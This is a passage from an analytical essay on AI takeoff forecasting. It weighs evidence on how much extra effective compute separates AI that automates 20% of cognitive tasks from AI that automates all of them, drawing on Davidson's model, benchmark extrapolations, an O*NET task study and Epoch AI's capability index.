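Davidson applies the same reasoning to animals, and the result depends largely on which animal is placed near the 20% mark. A human brain has about three times as much computing power as a chimpanzee's, and he allows for another factor of three from better learning. If a chimpanzee is below the 20% mark and a human is at 100%, the gap is 1 to 2 OOMs. Rats have brains about 100 times smaller than ours. If rats that had evolved for the purpose could do 20% of cognitive tasks, which he finds "not crazy", the gap is 4 to 6 OOMs.

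The reviewer adds that chimpanzees and humans have similar brain designs, so a growing primate brain would overtake us at nearly everything within about one doubling in size. AI has a different design and will probably be useful in many fields before it surpasses people in all of them.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect a sudden takeoff, see the jump from chimpanzees to humans as a sign that AI capabilities could also jump. Davidson counts this as weak evidence for an extremely narrow gap. Astral Codex Ten doubts that the comparison concerns the gap at all, because a new kind of AI might need far less compute than current methods and could arrive at any time. Narrowing the gap in a model built on effective compute wouldn't capture that possibility.

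### Jobs that are hard to automate in part

Before AGI, much of AI's economic effect will probably come from automating parts of jobs while people do the rest. Davidson's example is giving a presentation, which involves learning about the subject, then planning, writing, checking and delivering the talk. An AI that can write the talk helps only if someone gives it a plan in a suitable form. If preparing that plan takes as long as writing the talk, employers gain nothing until AI can do the planning as well. In that case, significant partial automation might arrive only shortly before full automation.

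The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which the gap is narrow. It imagines 100 small tasks and a set of jobs that each require 90 of them. AI masters the small tasks in random order, and employers can use it in a job only when it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. On average, this happens when AI has mastered about 89 of the 100. If the compute thresholds for the small tasks are spread evenly across 5 orders of magnitude, full automation comes only about 0.6 orders of magnitude after the first useful AI.

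The reviewer objects that this describes a delay in using AI, not a narrow gap. Both shorten the time between 20% and 100% automation, but they can lead to very different takeoffs. Suppose firms need two years to reorganise around each new system. AI keeps improving in the meantime, so its effect on the economy always trails its capabilities by two years. With a narrow gap, there is no such lag, and little extra compute separates weak AI from strong AI. The reviewer would model the delays explicitly.

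Evidence since 2023 is mixed. Programmers have delegated much of their coding while still doing the rest of their jobs, which is the kind of partial automation that should be rare if the argument is right. But software is easier to partly automate because its files are already in a form AI can use. On APEX-Agents, where AI has to find its materials among unrelated files, the best score was less than half the best on GDPval. The argument still justifies assuming a somewhat narrower gap for office work with disorganised files, though nobody has shown how much narrower.

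### Training on long tasks

In Cotra's estimates, training compute rises in proportion to the length of each training example. She calls this the horizon length, and defines it as how much data a model has to process before it is possible to tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model gets feedback almost immediately when it learns to predict the next word, but might need a year's results when it learns to run a business.

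A year has about 30 million seconds. If one-second examples were enough for the AI at the 20% mark and AGI needed year-long ones, the gap would be at least 7.5 OOMs, even if the models were the same size. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a less extreme comparison of 10 seconds to a month, which gives a little over 5 OOMs. Davidson gave this estimate a weight of only 2, because he wasn't sure that horizon length was a useful concept or that the two AIs would differ in it. He would give it more weight if AGI turned out to need a very large amount of compute.

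The reviewer's one real comparison is between AlphaStar and GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which were about the same size, with 139 million and 117 million parameters. But AlphaStar took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 10^19, a difference of more than 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). AlphaStar learned partly by playing whole games of StarCraft II against a league of other versions of itself, which gives slower and noisier feedback than predicting text. The reviewer notes that this difference could add to the spread among language tasks. If language tasks alone span 4 OOMs and learning by trial and error adds another 4, the easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task could be more than 8 OOMs apart, provided people pay for both kinds of work.

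The weak point is the assumption that feedback comes only at the end. A failed test reveals a mistake in a program long before the project is finished, and a model may learn skills on short tasks that carry over to long ones. Developers who can use such shortcuts will need much less than 5 OOMs of extra compute. The shortcuts are least likely to work for tasks such as business strategy, where nobody knows for months whether a decision was right, so those may be among the last tasks AI learns to do.

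### Averages and lower bounds

Davidson doesn't give a formula for combining his evidence, but his result is close to a weighted average. If we take 2.5 OOMs for human brains and 5 for long tasks, the five numerical estimates in his table average 4.2 OOMs under his weights. The difficulty of partial automation lowers the figure slightly.

The reviewer thinks this is the wrong way to combine the estimates, because several of them are lower bounds. If one survey shows that a mountain is at least 1,000 metres high and another shows at least 3,000, the mountain is at least 3,000 metres high, not about 2,000. A 2-OOM estimate from brain size therefore shouldn't reduce a 5-OOM estimate from other evidence. The reviewer would rely mainly on differences between domains and suspects that Davidson's gap is too narrow.

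The same reviewer thought that takeoff could still be much faster than Davidson predicted, because a trick like chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, might "rapidly" take AI to full automation. Developers have since built a generation of reasoning models on that idea. These models improved quickly, but the trick has not been enough for them to master all cognitive work.

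### How the gap affects easy tasks

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also uses the gap to set thresholds below 20%, although none of his evidence concerns them. The code divides the gap into 7 equal parts. It puts the 50% threshold 4 parts below AGI, 20% at 7 parts, 10% at 8.5, 5% at 9.5, and 0% at 10.5. With AGI at 10^36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, each part is 0.57 OOMs, so automation begins at 10^30 FLOP and reaches 5% at about 10^30.6.

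If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than expected, perhaps because they require training like AlphaStar's, and leaves the 20% threshold unchanged, the compute requirement for AGI rises to 10^39, the gap becomes 7 OOMs, and the 5% threshold falls to 10^29.5. Raising the estimate for the hardest tasks has therefore lowered the estimate for easy tasks. In the model, investors start spending much more once AI can readily perform 6% of tasks, which now happens about two and a half years sooner.

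A critic of the model rewrote the code so that the lower thresholds stayed in place, and takeoff in this example lengthened from 8.6 years to 11. There is some reason to link the lower thresholds to the upper ones, since if hard tasks lie close together, easy ones may too. But Davidson expects the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, and with his default values the code puts 1% and 20% less than 2 OOMs apart.

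### Standard deviations per order of magnitude

Redwood Research roughly estimates that an AI gains 1 to 1.2 standard deviations of human-like skill per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, with developers also using some of the extra compute to run more and faster copies. Standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and someone one standard deviation above the median outperforms about 84% of the group.

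The evidence comes mainly from tests that people also take. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-3.5. It scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, 1.2 higher on the law school entrance exam, and 1.9 higher on an advanced calculus exam. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous one by about 1 standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, and each probably had about ten times more effective compute for its reasoning training. Evidence from Go and brain size suggests faster gains, of 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM for Go and 2 to 6 for brain size.

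We can check Davidson's brain-size estimate directly against these rates. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so he implicitly assumes a gain of about 3.7 standard deviations per OOM. The table applies the rate of AI skill gain that Redwood Research found on tests to his two IQ ranges.

| IQ range | Standard deviations | Gap at Davidson's rate | Gap at 1.2 per OOM | Gap at 1 per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
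| 45 to 155 | 7.3 | 2 OOMs | 6.1 OOMs | 7.3 OOMs |
| 70 to 125 | 3.7 | 1 OOM | 3.1 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs |

The main argument for a narrow gap supports a gap of 3 to 7 OOMs when it uses the rate at which actual AI models improve per OOM. That rate is uncertain, and Redwood Research expects it to move closer to the brain's as AI improves. People who take law school exams are also not typical of the population. But exams are among the things AI does best, so its progress on other work may well be slower. Both this version of the argument and the original ignore that AI is better at some tasks than others, which could widen the gap further.

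### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

One of the AI Futures Model's developers estimates that effective compute increased about 10,000-fold (4 OOMs) from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the same size as Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% automation. If Davidson is right, an increase of that size, starting from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, would produce AI that can do all of them.

The actual step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 started far below 20% and ended far below 100%. Davidson put AI's share of cognitive tasks below 1% in 2023, the year of GPT-4. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI completed 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out.

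Davidson's default curve predicts a much bigger change. If GPT-4 was exactly at the 1% threshold, AI with 4 OOMs more effective compute should be able to do about 59% of cognitive tasks, or 27% if the gap between 20% and 100% automation is 7 OOMs. GPT-4 may have been well below the threshold, or the step may have been smaller than 4 OOMs. Redwood Research estimates progress at about 15-fold a year, or just under 3 OOMs between the two releases. But even a 3-OOM step from 1% would lead to 39% on the default curve. The curve is probably too steep at the bottom, and the gap may also be too narrow.

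The ability scores in *A Definition of AGI* rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5. At 30 points per 4 OOMs, a rise from 20% to 100% would take almost 11 OOMs, more than the top of Davidson's range. But these scores aren't automation shares. They weight all ten abilities equally, however much employers pay for them, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score for reasoning on new problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 and the score for hearing from 0 to 6, but the scores for storing memories, retrieving them and working quickly didn't change. If the remaining tasks depend on those three abilities, we can't extrapolate from the average to estimate how much compute they need.

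More recent results suggest a narrower gap. The record on the Remote Labor Index rose by almost 39 points in the 13 months to November 2026. Over the same period, effective compute rose by about 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs, based on the previous section's growth rates of 13-fold and 45-fold a year. If scores kept rising by the same amount per OOM, an 80-point increase would take only 2.5 to 3.7 OOMs. Better tools and longer time limits account for some of the gain, so compute alone probably raises scores more slowly. The index also covers a single kind of work, so its projects are probably closer together in difficulty than cognitive tasks in general.

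### Which widths still have support

A gap of 1 or 2 orders of magnitude has lost most of its support. That estimate relied on evidence from brain size and Go, which sets lower bounds on the gap, and AI has improved on exams more slowly than the brain comparison implied. Practical obstacles to partial automation could still narrow the gap somewhat, especially outside software, but they don't justify a particular number.

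Freelance projects and the narrower IQ range suggest a gap of at least 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), Davidson's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 suggests at least 4, and differences between domains suggest about 5. The gap is wider than that only if the last tasks need long, slow training or abilities that AI still lacks, and both are plausible. So if AGI needs about 10^36 FLOP, 5 or 6 OOMs is a better central guess than 4, and 8 is possible.

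If AGI needs much less compute than that, the ceiling lowers this estimate regardless of the other evidence. A forecaster can consistently predict both a low compute requirement and a wide gap only if they also think AI has already passed 20% automation.

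## Do tasks become automatable one by one or nearly all at once?

The width of the gap measures how much tasks differ in difficulty. If every task had the same compute threshold, a single training run would take AI from 0% to 100% and the gap would be zero. If the thresholds were spread evenly across 5 OOMs, weighted by value, each OOM would add 20 percentage points, so the gap from 20% to 100% would be 4 OOMs.

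An AI's success rate on a real task rises over a range of compute, not at a sharp threshold. Whether tasks become automatable one by one or nearly all at once therefore depends on how far apart tasks are in the compute they require, and on how much extra compute takes an AI from often failing at a task to often succeeding. AI takes over one kind of work after another if tasks are far apart and these ranges are narrow, but slowly gets better at everything at once if tasks are close together and the ranges are wide.

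### Extrapolating GPT-3's test scores

Part of Davidson's evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions. He took one projection to mean that larger successors of GPT-3 would solve some language benchmarks about 4 orders of magnitude before others. He guessed that the gap for paid work was wider, because economic tasks are much more varied.

The projection is Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Finnveden started from scores that OpenAI had published for eight models of different sizes, the largest of which was GPT-3, and took four steps:

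1. He sorted the tests into OpenAI's 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension. He rescaled the scores so that 0% meant random guessing and 100% meant his estimate of the best possible score.
2. He plotted the scores against each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Model size would have misled him, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That was far more text than the small models needed, so they did unusually well for their size.
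3. He fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the scores in each category.
4. He converted loss into compute using OpenAI's scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. For very large models, he took training compute to be 6 × parameters × tokens.

Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%, and thought the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic.

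Most categories improved at similar rates and had reached similar scores by GPT-3. Tests in which the model supplies a missing word or picks the right ending for a passage were among the most advanced, and they are close to what GPT-3 learned to do in training. The least advanced was ANLI, which tests whether a statement fits a description. People had written its questions over three rounds to fool a language model, and only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to improve on it. Two narrow skills, arithmetic and unscrambling words, showed no progress across the smaller models and then improved very quickly in larger ones.

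Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores across the benchmarks would take at least 3 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3 used, and more likely than not no more than 5 or 6. He thought such a model could easily automate the short tasks Cotra had listed, such as customer service, but probably not most of the economy. Solving all the benchmarks would therefore probably leave AI short of the top threshold.

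### How the projections held up

In 2022, Google published scores for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden added them to his graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* and found that PaLM's average was on trend. The model beat the projection on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and made large gains on ANLI. It matched the projection on common sense and reading, and fell below it on filling in missing words, answering factual questions and working out what a pronoun refers to.

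This success is limited because algorithms had improved in the two years since GPT-3, so a model that only matched the trend had arguably underperformed. Finnveden also considered his choice of S-curves poorly motivated and the weights in his average arbitrary. A later check against GPT-4 had the same limits and covered only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, because OpenAI reported no results on the others. The average was again about on trend.

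The 2023 version of the graph put an average score of 90% about 1 OOM away and 95% about 3 OOMs away. The extra five points would therefore take about 100 times more compute, even though most of the benchmarks were nearly solved. An average of several S-curves rises slowly near the top when most of the remaining errors come from the slowest benchmark. The automation curve would slow down in a similar way if a few kinds of work lagged behind the rest.

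The Chinchilla scaling law complicates the comparison with Davidson's gap. It lowers the compute needed for a given test score but raises the requirement in Cotra's brain-based approach, because a network of a given size needs more training data than under the older laws. When Finnveden put the new law into a rough copy of Cotra's model, the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who bases the bottom threshold on test scores and the top one on the brain should therefore widen the gap.

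### From years to OOMs

We can also estimate the spread from newer benchmarks if we know when AI started to make progress on a test and when it finished. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a test score rises roughly in line with a model's capability unless the test is much too easy or much too hard, which again gives an S-curve. We should measure the time between the lowest and highest scores that models can be expected to get, which aren't always 0% and 100%. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%.

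The spread in compute is this time multiplied by the growth of effective compute in OOMs a year. At the growth rates of 13-fold and 45-fold a year from Kwa's calculations, a test that goes from almost no correct answers to almost all in one year spans 1.1 to 1.7 OOMs. That range reflects only the uncertainty about growth. If developers trained their models on similar questions, the score rose faster than general ability, and the true spread is larger.

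This figure describes the spread within one test, whose questions are usually similar. The distance between tests matters more for the gap. Suppose AI scored 50% on a law exam at the start of 2024 and 50% on a test of managing a year-long project at the start of 2028. The two tests would be 4.5 to 6.6 OOMs apart, even if AI had gone from low to high scores on each within a few months.

### Crashing waves or rising tides

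*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* examines whether AI masters tasks in sequence or gets better at all of them together. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, its success rate climbs gradually across most tasks.

Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 screen the 18,786 tasks in O*NET and kept the 11,768 on which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. The July 2026 results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The study tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and five of them answered each example in at most 700 words.

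The graders were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that an example was realistic, then scored five answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. The researchers excluded and replaced about 43% of their initial data for failed attention checks, contradictory answers and similar problems.

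Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The graders also estimated how long each example would take a person, with a median of 2.75 hours. Success fell only slowly with length:

log-odds of success ≈ 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(minutes the task takes a person)

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For a 10-minute task, the formula gives log-odds of 0.75 and a success rate of 68%. For a 1,000-minute task (about 17 hours), it gives log-odds of 0.21 and a success rate of 55%.

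METR's time horizons come from the same kind of formula, fitted mostly to software and research tasks. Using METR's data, Mertens and colleagues got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. The table shows the difference for an AI that succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length.

| Change | Slope of −1.08 (METR's tasks) | Slope of −0.27 (O*NET tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| The task becomes 10 times as long | 34% | 53% |
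| The task becomes 100 times as long | 15% | 47% |
| A new model does equally well on tasks 10 times as long, and tries the original task | 82% | 66% |

On METR's tasks, the new model is fairly reliable where the old one was unreliable. On the O*NET tasks, the same tenfold gain in length raises the success rate by six percentage points, which someone doing that job might not notice. The flat slope also makes progress look very fast when measured by task length. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but success on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just above 70% in the third quarter of 2025, so the researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates.

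### Is the slope really that flat?

The study tests several explanations for its disagreement with METR. Some of METR's tasks take a person only seconds, but removing the shortest ones changes METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the graders' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Combining 41 models could also hide steep individual curves, but the curves for single models are mostly flat too.

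The remaining possible explanation is the nature of the work. A program with one serious bug fails, and a longer program has more places for one, whereas a memo or lesson plan with a weak paragraph may still be acceptable. The slopes for individual job families fit this explanation only partly. Computer and mathematical work has one of the steeper slopes, at −0.29, but this is far from METR's figure and close to the slope for management. In about half of the 22 job families, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero.

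The study's format may also flatten the curve. A 700-word answer can't contain five days of work unless most of that time goes into thinking or gathering information, and the prompt already supplies the information. On long tasks, graders may therefore be judging a plausible summary of the work. The researchers point out that the word limit might instead have hurt the models on long tasks, which would make the true slope even flatter than the measured one. Most answers were well below the limit, so neither effect is certain.

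More data has changed the slope only slightly. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.31 using about 17,000 evaluations. Some job families then appeared to have slopes as steep as −0.93, but by July the steepest was −0.39. The estimated doubling time for task length was also less stable than the overall slope, falling from 3.8 months to 2.7.

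Results on whole freelance projects look much more like a wave. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI's success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, a roughly 27-fold increase in the odds of success. In the O*NET study, the odds of success on a 1.5-hour task rose only about 1.5-fold a year. The comparison is imperfect because the two periods barely overlap, and better tools and longer time limits helped on the freelance projects. But those projects require finished files that a client would accept, which is closer to what automation involves than a short written answer is.

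### What a flat slope implies for the gap

The study doesn't measure compute, but its results can be roughly converted into compute. Nearly all its tasks take between 6 minutes and 5 days. If a day counts as 24 hours, the longest tasks are about 1,200 times as long as the shortest, or a little over 10 doublings. At 2.7 months per doubling, AI reaches any given success rate on the longest tasks about 2.3 years after it does on the shortest. If effective compute grows 13-fold to 45-fold a year, that gap equals 2.5 to 3.8 OOMs of effective compute.

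Differences between occupations are about as large. Among tasks that a language model could address, the only ones the study covers, the average success rate was 49.8% for legal tasks and 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. The odds of success are about 2.2 times as high in repair. If the odds grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, legal work is two to two and a half years behind repair, or roughly 2 to 4 OOMs.

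These distances assume that every task needs the same success rate before people would hand it to AI. But 50% may be enough where checking is quick, while other tasks may need 95%. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 19 to 1 at 95%. If the odds grow 1.5-fold a year, going from 50% to 95% takes more than seven years, or 8 to 12 OOMs. At the pace of the freelance projects, it takes about a year and less than 2 OOMs.

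A rising tide therefore doesn't guarantee a wide gap. If all tasks needed about the same reliability, a slow and even rise in success rates would bring most of them to that level within a few years of each other. A flat slope gives a wide gap only if tasks differ in the reliability they require, and only while the odds of success keep rising slowly. The study projects that by 2030 AI will complete most of the tasks studied acceptably 88% to 97% of the time, but describes this as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent rate.

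### Why tests may understate the spread of real work

Researchers choose test questions that are neither trivial nor impossible for current models, since a test on which every model scores 0% or 100% can't distinguish between them. Tests therefore underrepresent the easiest and hardest parts of people's work, which determine how wide the gap is. Finnveden acknowledged that this is partly why his categories looked so similar.

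The O*NET study has the same problem. Its first filter removed the 37% of tasks that GPT-4 rated as unlikely to benefit much from a language model. The remaining examples exclude anything that requires opening files, using software or talking to someone over several exchanges. If the excluded tasks are harder for AI, the true gap between easy and hard tasks is larger than the 2.5 to 3.8 OOMs estimated from task length alone.

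A benchmark of article writing would cover only part of a journalist's job. A language-processing researcher who commented on Finnveden's post pointed out that people had treated GPT-3's ability to write human-looking news articles as a sign of its abilities. But a journalist also has to decide what is newsworthy, find sources and build relationships with them, agree on how to use what they say, and judge whom to trust, and the news outlet is accountable for all of it. Writing the article may be one of the first parts of the job that AI can do.

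The same researcher argued that matching human scores is often an easy target. People disagree on many language tests because the questions are ambiguous and the graders lack context. A model can match the average person's score and still be too unreliable to depend on.

Benchmarks can also make ordinary work look harder than it is. Test designers often remove questions that earlier models answered correctly, so the remaining questions are unusually difficult. Finnveden guessed that 90% on most such tests corresponds to at least 99% in everyday use, and noted that people already rely on translation and spell-checking software that is right less than 99% of the time. This would lower the thresholds for easy tasks but not for the hard tasks that the tests omit, which is another reason to expect a wider gap between them.

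### Can many sudden jumps add up to a smooth curve?

AI can improve abruptly on single tasks while the share of all tasks it automates rises steadily. Suppose 100 equally valuable tasks have compute thresholds spread evenly over 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and AI goes from 0% to 100% on each task when it reaches that task's threshold. A worker whose job is one of those tasks sees it automated all at once, but the share of tasks automated rises by 2 percentage points for every tenth of an OOM, which is close to a straight line.

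Benchmark evidence fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* finds that compute predicts average scores across many tests moderately well, and scores on individual tests less well, though still better than a simple average would. In Finnveden's data, arithmetic had more benchmarks than any other category, so its sudden improvement bent the overall average upwards. Most of the bend disappeared when he weighted the categories equally.

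Some jumps come from the way a test is built. If an answer needs 20 correct steps and the grader gives no partial credit, a model that improves from 80% to 99% accuracy on each step goes from 1% to 82% on the test. The jump in arithmetic may have happened because GPT-3 reads text in chunks of several characters. One reader of Finnveden's post suggested that a model first has to memorise which digits each chunk stands for, and would learn much more smoothly if given single digits.

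The argument fails if many tasks depend on the same missing ability. If 30 of the 100 tasks required an AI to remember what it learned on the job last month, a method that gave AIs this ability would raise the automation share by up to 30 percentage points at once. This example is realistic, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Finnveden expected few surprises from scale alone, because most economic value comes from doing well on a wide range of tasks, but he didn't rule out a sudden advance in algorithms.

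A large increase in spending can also look like a jump, even when capabilities improve smoothly with compute, because AI reaches a given level several years early. This was arguably the case with GPT-3, since OpenAI used far more compute for it than for earlier models, but its scores stayed on the trend those models had set.

Davidson's model assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort. His simulations gave a 10% chance that AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in less than 0.8 years. He personally gives a 10% chance that it takes less than 0.3 years and a 3% chance that it takes less than about five weeks. He says he adjusted the results by eye, in part because the model leaves out sudden advances near AGI that a narrow gap can't represent. He also allowed for delays in training and deploying AI, which the model ignores, and lengthened the slowest scenarios. His evidence for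 these adjustments is thin. The benchmark projections and the O*NET study cover only language models, so they are a poor guide to how suddenly a different kind of AI would improve.

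## Does effective compute alone determine what an AI can do?

An automation curve's only input is effective compute, so under this approach any two AIs with the same effective compute can do the same tasks, however their developers got there. Suppose one developer trains an AI on 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and another uses 10^26 FLOP with algorithms 100 times as efficient. Both AIs have 10^28 effective FLOP, so a takeoff model gives them the same automation share.

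Effective compute alone determines what an AI can do only if better algorithms are worth the same multiple of compute at every scale and for every kind of task. Tasks also have to fall into a single order of difficulty, so that an AI able to do a hard one can do all the easier ones. If one AI can write software but not read floor plans, and another can do the reverse, no single number describes what both can do.

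### Evidence for a single number

The best evidence that effective compute determines what an AI can do comes from the scaling laws, which link compute to how well a language model predicts text. In an appendix to *GATE*, Epoch AI argues that the success of these laws partly vindicates people who forecast AI from computing power alone. In 1976, Moravec estimated that the brain's visual system had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computers then used for vision. Closing that gap at the pace of Moore's law would take about 40 years, and computers did become good at recognising images by around 2016. One successful forecast, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence, but the scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude of compute.

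Algorithms also improve steadily enough to be included in effective compute. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months in image recognition and about every 8 months in language modelling.

Predicting text well isn't the same as doing paid work, so the assumption also requires different abilities to improve together. Epoch AI tests this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks from its collection into one scale of general capability. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that took several of them, and models score higher for doing well on the harder ones.

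A single number summarizes an AI model's benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to tests of science, mathematics and programming. Most of the remaining variation looked like noise. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

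The index also rises with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 15 points per OOM. One point corresponds to roughly 17% more compute.

A straight line on the ECI scale doesn't show that each OOM of effective compute adds the same share of automated work, because the line could be a curve on another scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the spacing of ECI points depends on modelling assumptions. Similarly, a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 needn't be the same gain in ability as a rise from 115 to 130.

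### One ability, or many that developers improve together?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

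The next-largest pattern in Epoch's data is weak evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at using computers and working through long tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls the pattern "Claudiness" because five Claude models were at one end and five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and independent work, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. But the pattern was only borderline significant, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

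Timing also inflates the correlations. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years look more alike than they are, because models released years apart score differently on almost any task. Researchers also disagree about how many distinct abilities language models have. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found a single general factor, while another found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

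Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

Whether effective compute alone determines what an AI can do matters most for takeoff models if developers change their priorities. If an AI's abilities also depend on where developers direct their effort, effective compute predicts the share of tasks automated only as long as developers keep spreading that effort widely. In that case, a company that used its next two orders of magnitude of effective compute entirely on programming would get an AI far better at programming and little better at anything else.

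### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

Better algorithms can count as extra compute only if their benefit doesn't depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of different sizes with older and newer methods. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, a common earlier design, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Later refinements to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size they tested.

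They then extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, which was on the trend for notable models in 2023, though that year's largest training runs were far bigger. At that scale, they estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law, which both help more at larger scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, so multiplying a small model's compute by 3,360 would overstate its effective compute more than 100-fold.

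Measured growth in algorithmic efficiency also depends on which older method serves as the reference. In one example, a series of Transformers uses a newer, more efficient design called mixture of experts, and each model is trained on more compute than the last. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the growth is zero. Davidson measures software quality relative to 2020, so a different base year could change the growth rate as well as the starting value.

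Under these assumptions, growth from better algorithms depends partly on growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, so the 63% implies that every tenfold increase in compute makes the same algorithm look about 2.2 times as efficient relative to an LSTM. If compute stopped growing, this part of software progress would stop too.

By contrast, the earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to published results and found that changes in how efficiency scales with compute had contributed very little. Controlled experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, but its size is uncertain because the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and researchers have never tuned LSTMs as carefully as Transformers.

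Cunningham and colleagues show how much this could matter for takeoff. They compare the usual formula with an extreme alternative, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

- usual formula: C = A × T
- scale-dependent formula: C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, both formulas give a C of 10,000. If AI researchers then make algorithms 100 times better while compute stays the same, the usual formula gives 1,000,000. The other still gives 10,000, because the developer doesn't have enough compute to benefit from the new algorithms, so under that formula a takeoff driven by software alone would stall.

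The extreme formula probably exaggerates the problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have produced algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that work better at a fixed scale.

### Data, practice and feedback

Davidson lists the absence of data and training environments among his framework's limitations. An environment is a practice setting, such as a simulated office computer, where an AI attempts tasks and gets a score. *GATE* also leaves out data, and Epoch AI warns that this could make its automation dates too early, especially for tasks where data is expensive to collect.

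Takeoff models partly account for data by counting better data as better software, because it makes each FLOP more useful. But data and algorithms improve in different ways. A researcher can copy a better algorithm at no cost, while a company that wants AI to learn insurance negotiation may have to pay people to negotiate, record the results and judge them.

The evidence on how much data has mattered is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a claim by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison that found a newer set of web text made training about 10 times as efficient, though most older sets were within a factor of three of one another. These gains are small compared with the overall improvement, which is a factor in the thousands. But they concern text on the web, and many paid tasks leave no public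 record to learn from.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and learns from its score, raises a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason step by step was worth about 10 times more compute in ordinary training, averaged over many kinds of task. If the training were worth 100 times more compute for programming, where a computer can check the answer, but did not help with managing clients, averaging the two in orders of magnitude would still give 10-fold, which would be wrong for both tasks.

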